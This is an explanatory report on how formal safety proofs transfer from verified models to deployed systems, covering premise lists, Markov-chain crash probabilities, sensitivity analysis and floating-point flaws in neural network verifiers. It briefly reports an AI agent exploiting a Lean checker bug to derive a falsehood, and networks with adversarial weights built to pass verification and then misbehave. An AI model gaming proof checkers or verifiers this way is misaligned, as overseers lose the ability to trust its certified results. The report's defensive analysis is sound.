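# How much a safety proof transfers when the verified model differs from the deployed system

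## What a safety proof says about a model

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system never enters some dangerous state, or enters it with at most a stated probability. Engineers have produced such proofs for machines that carry people. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists its applications, which include railway systems, obstacle avoidance for ground robots and ACAS X, the next-generation collision avoidance system for aircraft.

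A safety proof applies to a mathematical description of the aircraft or train, called the verified model. The deployed system is the actual aircraft or train, with its software, hardware and surroundings. The two always differ somewhere. *Quest for correctness*, a standard course at RWTH Aachen, warns that this kind of verification is "only as good as the model of the system". This is true, but it gives little help to someone deciding whether to fly an aircraft when the model behind its proof is known to be slightly wrong.

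The problem has become more pressing because the controller is now often a learned policy. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on what the system observes, and a learned one is usually a neural network that nobody can check by reading. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods for proving properties of such networks after training. It finds that most of these methods assume the analyst knows the environment's dynamics or can approximate them accurately, while real systems face disturbances and conditions that drift.

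### A conditional statement

In *Safe AI for CPS*, a set of slides on combining learning with proof, Platzer considers the claim that a car driving towards a stopped car always stays behind it. The moving car's controller repeatedly chooses to accelerate or brake, and between choices the car moves for at most T seconds under the usual equations of motion. Without further conditions the claim is false, since nothing stops the controller from accelerating into the stopped car. If the controller accelerates only when that is safe, the claim still fails for a car that starts two metres away at motorway speed. It becomes provable if we also assume that the car starts with enough room to stop, given its speed and brakes.

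Logicians write the theorem as P → [α]Q, where P is the starting condition, α is the model, Q is the safety property, and the brackets mean "after every run of". The formula means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every run of the model.

Applying the proof to a car on a road requires two premises that the proof doesn't contain: that the car starts in a state where P holds, and that whatever it does next is something α can also do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, treat the second as an empirical claim, which no mathematical derivation can establish. Conformance testing gathers evidence for it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, likewise describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It adds that the methods of 2025 could not give strong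 assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

A bouncing ball shows more clearly than a car what happens when an assumption is false. Platzer proves that a ball dropped from height H always stays between the ground and H. The proof assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards, and that the damping coefficient c equals 1, so a bounce loses no speed. It then uses an invariant, a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step of the model, and implies the safety property. This lets a short argument cover infinitely many runs without checking each one. For the ball, the invariant is an exact trade-off between height and speed, 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is the height, v the velocity and g the strength of gravity. Since v² is never negative, x can never exceed H.

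The proof assumes c = 1, but real balls lose speed at every bounce. The height bound still holds for them, because a ball that loses speed rises less. Replacing the equality with 2gx ≤ 2gH − v² repairs the proof, since this new invariant holds for any c between 0 and 1. Throwing the ball upwards from H instead of dropping it also makes a premise false. The theorem is still true of the model, but the ball rises above H.

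The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls an argument valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if its premises are also true. An argument with a false premise gives its conclusion no support, though the conclusion may still be true for other reasons. Someone who finds a mismatch between model and system has therefore learned that the proof, as it stands, no longer supports the safety claim, but not that the system is unsafe. The lossy bounce and the upward throw are both mismatches, and only an analysis of how each affects the height shows which one is harmless.

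A proof can also succeed because its premises are too strong. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a model of an automated vehicle whose assumptions leave braking as the only possible behaviour. A faulty controller then passes verification, because the proof never depends on what the controller does. In the extreme case, nothing satisfies the starting condition P, so P → [α]Q is true of any controller. Stronger premises make a proof easier to find, but the proof then applies to fewer systems. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) gives a milder example, a model verified under the assumption of zero measurement noise, which would fail almost every check on the real machine. According to the same paper, if a model leaves out much of the real system's safe behaviour, whether verification succeeds may have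 no bearing on whether the system is safe.

A mismatched model is only one of the ways in which a proof can mislead. Kang and Kim list four conditions on which a safety proof depends and which it does not establish:

- the program that checks the proof accepts only genuine proofs;
- the underlying mathematical theory is consistent;
- the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by safety;
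- the model matches the deployed system.

Proof checkers can still have soundness bugs. Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three in a single 2026 release, and an AI agent had used one of them to derive a falsehood in two separate ways. But fixing the checker or better understanding the theory benefits every proof that relies on it. KeYmaera X keeps its soundness-critical code to a core of under 2,000 lines, so people have less to trust. In contrast, each deployment needs its own argument that the model matches the system, and the rest of this report focuses on that condition.

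*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems, addresses the objection that this approach asks for too much because the world is too complicated to model well. It argues that any safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, since people can test an assumption once it is written down, but the assumption may still be false.

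### Never, and rarely

The stronger of two kinds of safety claim is a yes-or-no guarantee that the system will never enter the unsafe set from any allowed starting state. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that navigates among obstacles and must never reach a collision state. This guarantee covers whole trajectories, so it is much harder to prove than a claim about single decisions. A policy can respond correctly to small sensor errors at each step and still drift into a collision as the errors accumulate.

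A probabilistic guarantee allows the bad event but bounds its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that the system always meets its specification or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) claims a guarantee of the second kind, that the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most p. The proof covers a decision tree that imitates the neural policy, and the tree and the network disagree in 2.1% of cases. The verified model can therefore differ from the deployed system in its controller as well as in its environment.

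A yes-or-no guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible. It still holds if a disturbance included in the model turns out to be fifty times more common than expected, but it can fail if the model omits a single transition into the unsafe set. A probabilistic guarantee also depends on how likely the transitions are, so the model can be wrong in more ways, but a small error in one probability usually changes the bound only slightly.

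### Chains, decisions and the chance of reaching a bad state

Probabilistic guarantees need a probabilistic model, and the simplest one in common use is the Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, a starting state and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choice. In each state some actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A policy settles the choice. In the general definition of Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a policy may look at the entire history and may pick actions at random; the simpler kind, which is enough here, looks only at the current state. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The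 probability of moving from state s to state s′ in that chain is

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(s, a) · P(s, a, s′),

where π(s, a) is how often the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is how often that action leads to s′. Suppose a drone's policy takes a short route on half its steps, that each step on the short route leads to trouble with probability 0.02, and that the long route never does. The chain then has a single transition to trouble with probability 0.01. Retrain the policy so that it prefers the short route, and this number rises although the air has not changed at all.

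The quantity to bound is the reachability probability, which is the chance that a run from a given state ever enters a target set, here the unsafe states. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) states the standard result that these probabilities are the unique solution to a system of linear equations. In this system, every target state has the value 1, every state that cannot reach the target has the value 0, and each remaining state's value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Setting the zeros first ensures uniqueness, because a state that loops on itself forever would otherwise contribute the equation x = x, which every number solves.

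Software does this for chains too large to solve by hand. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers modeled neural controllers and their surroundings as Markov chains or MDPs and verified probability bounds on them, in one case with the model checker PRISM.

### A four-state mission

A learned policy flies a drone on a mission. With the policy fixed, the verified model is a Markov chain with four states: Working, Hazard, Crash and Done. Every mission starts in Working and ends when it reaches Done or Crash.

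| From | To | Probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Done | d = 0.10 |
| Working | Hazard | p = 0.01 |
| Working | Working | 0.89 |
| Hazard | Crash | c = 0.05 |
| Hazard | Working | 0.95 |

No proof can guarantee that the drone never crashes in this model, because it can go from Working to Hazard and from there to Crash. The only open question is how likely a crash is.

Write w for the probability of ever crashing from Working, and h for the same probability from Hazard. Crash has the value 1 and Done the value 0. The two remaining states give two equations:

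w = 0.89w + 0.01h

h = 0.05 + 0.95w

Put the second into the first and collect the terms in w. This gives 0.11w = 0.0005 + 0.0095w, hence 0.1005w = 0.0005, and w is about 0.0050. With letters in place of numbers, the same steps give

w = pc / (d + pc).

In the formula, trips into Hazard that end well cancel out because they return the drone to Working, where it began. The mission can then end in only two ways. The drone either finishes, with weight d = 0.10 per step, or crashes by way of Hazard, with weight pc = 0.0005. Finishing is 200 times as likely, so one mission in 201 ends in a crash. An average mission lasts about ten steps.

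The safety claim that goes with the proof is "the probability of a crash is at most 0.01 per mission". The model meets this claim, with about five crashes expected over 1,000 missions compared with the ten that the claim allows.

The theorem assumes that each mission starts in Working and that the three numbers d, p and c are exact. It also assumes that no transitions exist beyond the five in the table, so the drone never goes straight from Working to Crash, and that the fifth visit to Hazard is no more dangerous than the first, whatever the earlier visits did to the battery. Suilen and colleagues call the requirement for exact probabilities "often prohibitive in practice", since in most applications people estimate the probabilities from data. An interval MDP relaxes this requirement by requiring only a lower and an upper bound on each probability.

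If only the numbers in the table are wrong, the crash probability is still pc/(d + pc), but it may no longer be under 0.01. If the table is missing a transition, such as a gust throwing the drone from Working directly into the ground, the formula itself is wrong, and better estimates of d, p and c won't fix it. The theorem about the table remains true in both cases, but whether fewer than one in a hundred real missions ends in a crash depends on the type and size of the error.

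## Finding where the deployed system departs from the model

The first step is to list every premise of the proof and write next to each one how it could be false. The car approaching an obstacle is a good example to practise on. In a paper with the same title as the slides, Platzer and Nathan Fulton give a more detailed version of that proof. Here p and v are the car's position and speed, o is the obstacle's position, A and B are the rates at which the car accelerates and brakes, and T is again the longest time between the controller's choices. The new element is a disturbance d, never above d_max, which adds to the car's acceleration. The theorem is that p < o at all times, as long as the car starts with

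o − p > v² / (2(B − d_max)).

The right-hand side is the distance the car needs to stop when the disturbance works against the brakes as hard as the model allows. The list for this proof might look like this:

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The car starts with enough room to stop | The driver switches the controller on too late |
| The disturbance never exceeds d_max | The road is steeper than anyone planned for |
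| The brakes slow the car at rate B | The road is wet |
| The obstacle never moves | The stopped car rolls backwards |
| The controller knows p, v and o exactly | The radar overstates the gap |
| The controller chooses again within T seconds | Another program holds up the processor |
| The controller computes with exact real numbers | The on-board computer rounds |
| p < o means that there has been no collision | p is the middle of the car, and the bumper is further forward |

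Only the first two premises appear as conditions in the theorem. The others are implicit in the model. For example, nothing in the model changes o, so the obstacle can't move. Someone who reads only the stated conditions will miss premises like this, so it helps to go through the model line by line and ask what each line rules out.

Some premises are claims that the proof writers chose to assume rather than prove. *SoK* (2026), a review of verification tools for zero-knowledge proofs, gives the example of OpenVM, whose correctness proofs assume the soundness of the argument that connects its components.

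*Pre-QED* (2026) shows how specific a list of premises can be. It describes a system that proves that a software library never crashes when called by a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the library. The proof covers only the calls that the harness makes, with inputs under 64 MB, in a single-threaded Linux process on a RISC-V processor. A programmer who wants to call the library from several threads can see that the proof doesn't cover this.

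### Five kinds of difference

It helps to sort the ways in which premises fail, because different remedies work for different failures.

The simplest failure is a wrong probability or constant. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second, B is 6 metres per second squared and d_max is 1. The formula requires a gap of 90 metres. If a wet road reduces the real braking rate to 4, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop even without any disturbance, so a car that starts 100 metres away meets the condition and still hits the obstacle. Sensitivity analysis, which the next section covers, measures how much such an error matters. If it matters a lot, engineers can use data to bound the number and prove safety for every value within the bounds.

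A model can also lack a transition or a physical effect, such as a stopped car rolling backwards. Conformance testing can reveal such omissions by comparing the system's recorded behaviour with what the model allows. A runtime monitor can catch some events that testing missed, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

The controller in the theorem uses the true state, while the real one uses an estimate, which can contain sensing errors. A radar that overstates the gap by ten metres lets the car keep accelerating until it is ten metres too close to be sure of stopping. If ten metres is the largest possible error, the designer can subtract ten metres from every reading. More general methods extend this idea to carry a proof over to a system that stays close to its model. Such a bound is much harder to find for a neural network that interprets camera images, especially in a new environment.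 The section on certifying learned policies returns to this problem.

The software, its timing and its arithmetic can also differ from the mathematical model. A controller that responds half a second late lets the car travel another 15 metres. Conformance testing can reveal delays like this, and a proof with some margin can still hold if the delays are small. Accounting for rounding requires verifiers that model the computer's arithmetic. The last part of this section discusses them.

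Finally, the safety property may not express what people intended. If p is the middle of a four-metre car, the bumper touches the obstacle while p is still two metres short of it, so the theorem still holds when the car crashes. None of the later steps reliably finds this error, because they all compare the system with the same formula. People have to find it by comparing the formula with what they want, and the final claim should state the property in plain words so that others can check it too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents that built formally verified checkers, reports that reviews of the specifications found defects, including some in published standards. Independent reviewers who looked for concrete counterexamples found errors that the agents' own tests had missed.

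### Where verified software has failed

Verified software provides some evidence about which premises fail in practice. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data consistent across several servers. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs:

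| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | Under some conditions, IronFleet's tools accepted incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once |

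The researchers spent more than eight months on the work and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols, which the proofs covered, but found none. The failures they did find came from false assumptions behind the proofs. Mature distributed systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have prevented such bugs here.

Chapar is a software example of a transition missing from the model. The published algorithms it is based on assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. A repeated packet could make a server reapply an old update and overwrite a newer one. If a packet was lost, clients of the receiving server never saw that update, and sometimes never saw later ones either.

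The bugs were in a small part of the code that the proofs relied on. The specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, far less than the operating system and verifier. This suggests that people with limited time should look first at the places where verified code meets unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these places that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they studied only three research prototypes and deliberately left out bugs in the operating system and hardware, so their results don't show that such bugs are safe to ignore.

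Proof checkers belong on the list too, and running a second one doesn't always help. According to Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, in July 2026 both Lean's kernel and a separate checker, Nanoda, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Someone traced the false disproof to a bug in Lean's kernel three days after it was published.

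### The arithmetic of a deployed neural network

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region. A common example is robustness, which means the network gives the same answer for every image within a distance ε of a given image. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits, and rounds after each operation.

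In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but single precision can give 0. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can represent only every second whole number. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it to 2²⁴, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision keeps 53 digits, so it stores 2²⁴ + 1 exactly and gives 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts before adding 1.

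A single neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software and hardware. The order affects rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the same input. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations despite rounding differences, lists causes such as software merging several operations into one or the scheduler running parallel work in a different order.

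Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a certificate false. They tested MIPVerify, a verifier designed to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They ran the networks it checked using several implementations of the same calculation from the machine-learning library PyTorch. For each implementation, they found images that MIPVerify had certified as robust even though the network classified nearby images differently. The rounding errors differed between implementations, so a network that is safe on one machine may fail on another.

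A verifier can account for its own rounding with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so the true value stays between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-valued output. They argue that a verifier should instead be practically sound, meaning that its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever order the additions happen in. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval arithmetic and its variants.

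The slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) include an example that adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision. The exact answer is 2⁵³ + 2.

| Order of addition | Computed result | Interval computed in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

A verifier that computes 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 by adding the two ones first will get exactly 2⁵³ + 2, which is correct for real numbers. A deployed computer that starts with 2⁵³ will output 2⁵³, because it rounds away each 1, and this result lies outside the verifier's interval. A practically sound verifier has to cover every order of addition that the deployed system might use, and the 2025 paper argues that this takes far more computation.

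The same paper tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. All of them were vulnerable, so a network could pass verification and then misbehave once deployed.

For ordinary networks the danger is much smaller. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a certifier that is formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers he found some, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the values usually certified for these networks, between 0.14 and 0.3, his search found none for ordinary test images, though this doesn't prove that none exist. When he assumed that an adversary chose the weights, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates were false, while the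 networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Rounding is therefore probably a minor issue for people who trained their own network, but a certificate that ignores it isn't reliable for a network downloaded from a stranger.

### Verifiers that account for rounding

Many well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV, still assume that the network computes with real numbers. Murray's new method is one of several that do not. It starts from a standard test that uses the network's margin, the lead of the winning class over a competing one. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin at x is larger than Lε, no input within ε of x can change the answer. This reasoning fails under floating point, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore requires a larger margin:

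computed margin at x > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε of x. The formula for these bounds holds for any order of addition.

Accounting for rounding errors lowers the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified, by an amount that depends on the network. The share fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on a network that reads handwritten digits, and from 35.95% to 16.96% on one for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Measuring the rounding errors before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. The check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. The method correctly certifies nothing on the networks with adversarial weights, but it also certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. An older verifier, ERAN, also accounts for rounding, but its single-precision version certifies almost nothing on four of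 the five networks that Murray compared. Szász reports building two verifiers designed to handle changes in the order of addition, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which were still awaiting publication in February 2026.

Another approach is to choose a network for which rounding never happens. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studies small networks whose weights a language model writes from a description of the task. These weights are mostly small integers or short binary fractions, so each term in a sum is a whole multiple of the same small unit. If the absolute values of the terms add up to at most 2²⁴ units, single precision stores every partial sum exactly, and the order of addition doesn't matter. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ fails this test because the absolute values of its terms add up to 2²⁵ + 1. The researchers certified 12 of 15 networks on every input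 in a stated range, mostly by checking this condition. One certified network validates the check digit in card numbers, and its certificate covers all 10¹⁶ possible inputs. Networks trained in the usual way rarely have such weights.

Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers, is a more general solution. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number grows too large to store. Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks, which use a form of this arithmetic, to eliminate floating-point problems, but quantized networks often lose considerable accuracy.

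All of these certificates still depend on assumptions about the deployed machine. The guarantee from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fails if the hardware switches to a 16-bit format to save time, or if the software uses certain fast methods for convolution, a common operation in image networks. Murray found that TensorFlow, another standard machine-learning library, replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. His theory can cover this case with slightly larger error bounds, but it does not yet cover merged operations or hardware-specific code. His proofs are machine-checked, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code.

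Finding out what arithmetic a deployed network uses can take work. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, doesn't contain enough implementation detail to determine the arithmetic. Some researchers verify the network's C code instead, though so far this works only for small networks. Measurement tools such as FPRev can recover the order in which a given combination of software and hardware adds numbers. The entry for arithmetic in the list of premises should name the precision, rounding rule, software version and hardware, and someone should check it again whenever any of these changes.

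## Measuring how fast the guarantee weakens

A list of premises shows where a proof could fail, but not which failures would matter. The drone's real chance of entering Hazard may be 0.011 per step instead of 0.01, or its chance of finishing may be 0.09 instead of 0.10. Someone with limited time for test flights needs to know which numbers to measure more carefully, and how wrong they can be before the claim of at most one crash in 100 missions becomes false.

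### Derivatives of the crash probability

A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are formulas in one or more unknown parameters. The mission model is parametric if we leave d, p and c as unknowns, so that the chance of staying in Working is 1 − d − p. Choosing a value for each parameter gives an ordinary Markov chain. The same parameter can appear in many transitions. For example, one chance of slipping can apply in every state where a robot stands on gravel.

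The probability of reaching a bad state is then a ratio of two polynomials in the parameters, like w = pc/(d + pc). Salmani and Katoen (2021), in *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, point out that this formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, so for large models it may be impractical to write down. The derivatives are still easy to find, because we can differentiate the linear equations without solving them first. For the mission, these equations are

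w = (1 − d − p)w + ph

h = c + (1 − c)w

Differentiate both with respect to p, and write w′ and h′ for the derivatives:

w′ = (1 − d − p)w′ + ph′ + (h − w)

h′ = (1 − c)w′

The unknowns w′ and h′ have the same coefficients as w and h had, and only the constant terms are new. Putting the second equation into the first gives

w′ = (h − w) / (d + pc) = 0.0498 / 0.1005 ≈ 0.495.

A mission spends an average of 1/(d + pc) steps, or about 9.95, in Working, and it can enter Hazard at each one. The difference h − w is how much more likely a crash is from Hazard than from Working. The derivative is therefore the average number of steps at which the error can act, multiplied by how much it raises the probability of a crash when it does.

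The same steps give the other two derivatives. The last column below comes from the exact formula and shows how far each parameter can move before the claim fails, if the other two are right.

| Parameter | Value in the model | Derivative of w | Claim fails when it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, Working to Hazard | 0.01 | 0.495 | above 0.0202 |
| c, Hazard to Crash | 0.05 | 0.099 | above 0.101 |
| d, Working to Done | 0.10 | −0.050 | below 0.0495 |

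An error of 0.001 in p changes the crash probability five times as much as an error of 0.001 in c. But people rarely know all the parameters to the same absolute accuracy. If each parameter could be off by 10%, the errors could be 0.001 in p, 0.005 in c and 0.01 in d, and each would change the crash probability by about 0.0005. It is therefore useful to rank the parameters by multiplying each derivative by the plausible error in that parameter.

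Derivatives describe small changes, so estimates based on them can be far off for large ones. If the real values are p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and d = 0.08, adding the three effects gives an estimate of 0.016, but the true crash probability is 0.024. The estimate is too low because p and c are multiplied together. Doubling both quadruples pc, but the linear estimate adds the two increases separately.

The estimate in that example is still above 0.01, so it leads to the right conclusion. With p = 0.015, c = 0.075 and d unchanged, the estimate is 0.0099, so the claim seems to hold even though the true value is 0.0111.

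The parameter with the smallest derivative can have the largest effect when its error is large. If strong headwinds cut d to 0.001, the linear estimate is again 0.0099, but the drone spends so long in the air that it crashes on one mission in three. Derivatives can rank parameters by the effect of small errors, but they can't guarantee that the claim still holds under an error of a given size.

### Models with thousands of parameters

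*Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) applies the same differentiation to large models. The method solves the model once, then solves one more system of linear equations per parameter, each with the same coefficients. This becomes slow with thousands of parameters, so the paper also gives a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently, to find the parameters with the highest derivatives without computing the other derivatives.

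The researchers measured the time this takes on grid worlds, where a vehicle moves across many types of terrain and may slip on each:

| States | Parameters | Solving the model | All derivatives | Highest derivative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 921 | 2 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| 80,000 | 1,000 | 26 s | 613 s | 49 s |
| 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 903 s | 37,078 s | 1,550 s |

The 37,078-second figure, a little over ten hours, is extrapolated from ten parameters. Finding the most influential parameter took 26 minutes. With 10,000 parameters and 1.28 million states, solving the model alone took longer than the one-hour limit.

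A smaller example from the same paper shows why the ranking should account for the size of the likely error. A vehicle must deliver a package across five types of terrain, and engineers have estimated the chance of slipping on each from samples. Their model predicts a trip of 25.51 steps, while the true average is 21.62. The third terrain has a derivative of zero because the route never crosses it. The fourth has the highest derivative, but the engineers already have 60 samples of it and only 12 of the first. Badings and colleagues therefore differentiate a worst-case bound on the trip length with respect to the number of samples. One more sample of the first terrain should lower this bound by about 2.74 steps, compared with 0.07 for the fourth.

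They tested this rule on a grid world and on a drone model with 1,053 parameters. In both, it needed fewer samples to approach the true answer than three other strategies did, including sampling every parameter equally.

### When a whole row is uncertain

The derivative in p assumes that extra trips into Hazard replace steps on which the drone would have stayed in Working. If they replace steps on which it would have finished, they do more harm, because the drone also stays in the air longer. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) covers every way of shifting probability among the transitions that leave the same state.

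They measure a shift by Δ, the sum of the absolute changes in the row. Each row has a condition number κ, and for small shifts the result should stay within

w ± (κ₁Δ₁ + κ₂Δ₂ + …).

For each row, κ is half the difference between the largest and smallest derivatives of the result with respect to the probabilities in that row. The worst small shift moves probability from the least harmful successor to the most harmful one. The factor of one half is needed because Δ includes the moved probability twice, once for the successor that loses it and once for the successor that gains it.

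In the Working row, Done is the least harmful successor, with a crash probability of 0, and Hazard is the most harmful, with 0.0547. Multiplying the difference by the 9.95 steps spent in Working and halving the result gives κ = 0.272. The Hazard row has κ = 0.050 because the drone seldom visits Hazard. Moving 0.001 of probability from Done to Hazard makes Δ = 0.002 and raises the crash probability by about 0.00054, slightly more than the 0.0005 that the derivative in p gives.

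Condition numbers share the main weakness of derivatives. Su and Rosenblum tested theirs on a protocol that devices use to choose network addresses. At a distance of 0.006, the probability of avoiding an address clash changed by 0.000048, slightly more than the predicted maximum of 0.000047. They conclude that condition numbers predict the effect of small shifts adequately but not rigorously. In another test, on a four-state puzzle, two of the six shifts moved the result exactly to the edge of the predicted range, so a smaller κ would have made that range too narrow.

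### Estimating derivatives from simulated runs

The methods so far need a finite list of states and a table of all transition probabilities. A real drone has a continuous position and speed, so no such table exists. *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, October 2026) shows how to estimate the derivatives from simulated runs alone.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Its derivative equals that product times a sum over the steps, where each term is the derivative of the step's probability divided by that probability. An analyst can therefore simulate runs as usual, compute this sum for each run, replace it with zero if the run ends safely, and average the results.

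For the parameter p in the mission, each step from Working to Hazard adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the score. Each step that stays in Working subtracts 1/0.89 (about 1.12), because raising p makes such steps rarer. Other steps add nothing. A drone that stays in Working twice, enters Hazard and crashes scores about 97.75. The average score over all missions, including those that score zero, is exactly the derivative, 0.495.

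This estimate is unbiased, but it is noisy when crashes are rare. Only about 500 of 100,000 simulated missions end in a crash, so the derivative has a typical error of about 5%. A safer system crashes less often, so it needs more simulated missions to reach the same accuracy.

Gall and colleagues report similar accuracy on randomly generated models, where 100,000 runs gave a 5% error across all derivatives together. On models with about 260,000 states, an exact solver took more than 200 seconds. Sampling time grew far more slowly because it depends on the length of a run, not on the number of states. Their experiments maximise rewards rather than estimate rare failures, so they don't show how well the method works for very safe systems.

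The method requires that runs end with probability 1, that their average length is bounded, and that any transition with probability zero also has a derivative of zero. Badings and colleagues similarly assume that no transition appears or disappears as the parameters change. Neither method will therefore detect a transition that the model left out.

### A bound from running two models side by side

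Certifying a claim requires a bound that holds for every change up to a stated size. The simplest such bound limits how much two models can differ over N steps. It uses the per-step error e, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' transition probabilities, measured in the state where that sum is largest. Raising p by 0.0001 and lowering the chance of staying in Working by the same amount gives e = 0.0001.

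Now run both models from the same starting state and choose their steps together:

1. For each possible next state, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities. These shared amounts add up to at least 1 − e.
2. With that total probability, pick the next state from the shared part and move both models to it.
3. Otherwise, pick each model's next state from what is left of its own probabilities, so the two runs may separate.

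Each model, viewed alone, still moves with its correct probabilities. The runs stay together for one step with probability at least 1 − e, and for N steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᴺ. If they stay together, either both crash or neither does. The probability of a crash within N steps can therefore differ between the models by at most

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ,

which is never more than Ne. Probability theorists call this argument a coupling. It applies to any event that depends only on the first N steps, and it allows the deployed system to have transitions that the verified model lacks.

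Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the same bound for models whose states differ, provided that paired states look the same to an observer and each can match the other's moves to within an error of e. They also show that no smaller bound works for every pair of models. It follows that a tester who sees one run and must guess which of two equally likely models produced it is right with probability at most ½ plus half the bound. With e = 0.0001 and 100 steps, that maximum is 50.5%.

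Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap of probabilities to tighten the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. The lemma bounds the error in a policy's expected total reward when its environment differs from the model. The older version adds the full per-step error at every step, even after the two models' predictions no longer overlap. Suppose that each step earns a reward of at most 1, that the run ends with probability 0.01 after each step, and that e = 0.02. The expected total reward can't exceed 100, but the old bound on the error is 198. The new bound is 66, and some pairs of models reach it.

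The horizon bound suits short missions. With e = 0.0001, it is 0.001 after ten steps, 0.095 after 1,000 and 0.63 after 10,000. It also applies to differences between controllers, such as the decision tree in the first section, which disagreed in 2.1% of cases with the neural network it imitated. If the chance of disagreement were at most 2.1% at each step, regardless of what had happened before, the bound would be 0.19 after ten steps and 0.88 after 100. The measured 2.1% is an average and does not establish even these bounds, because the disagreements could cluster in the most dangerous states.

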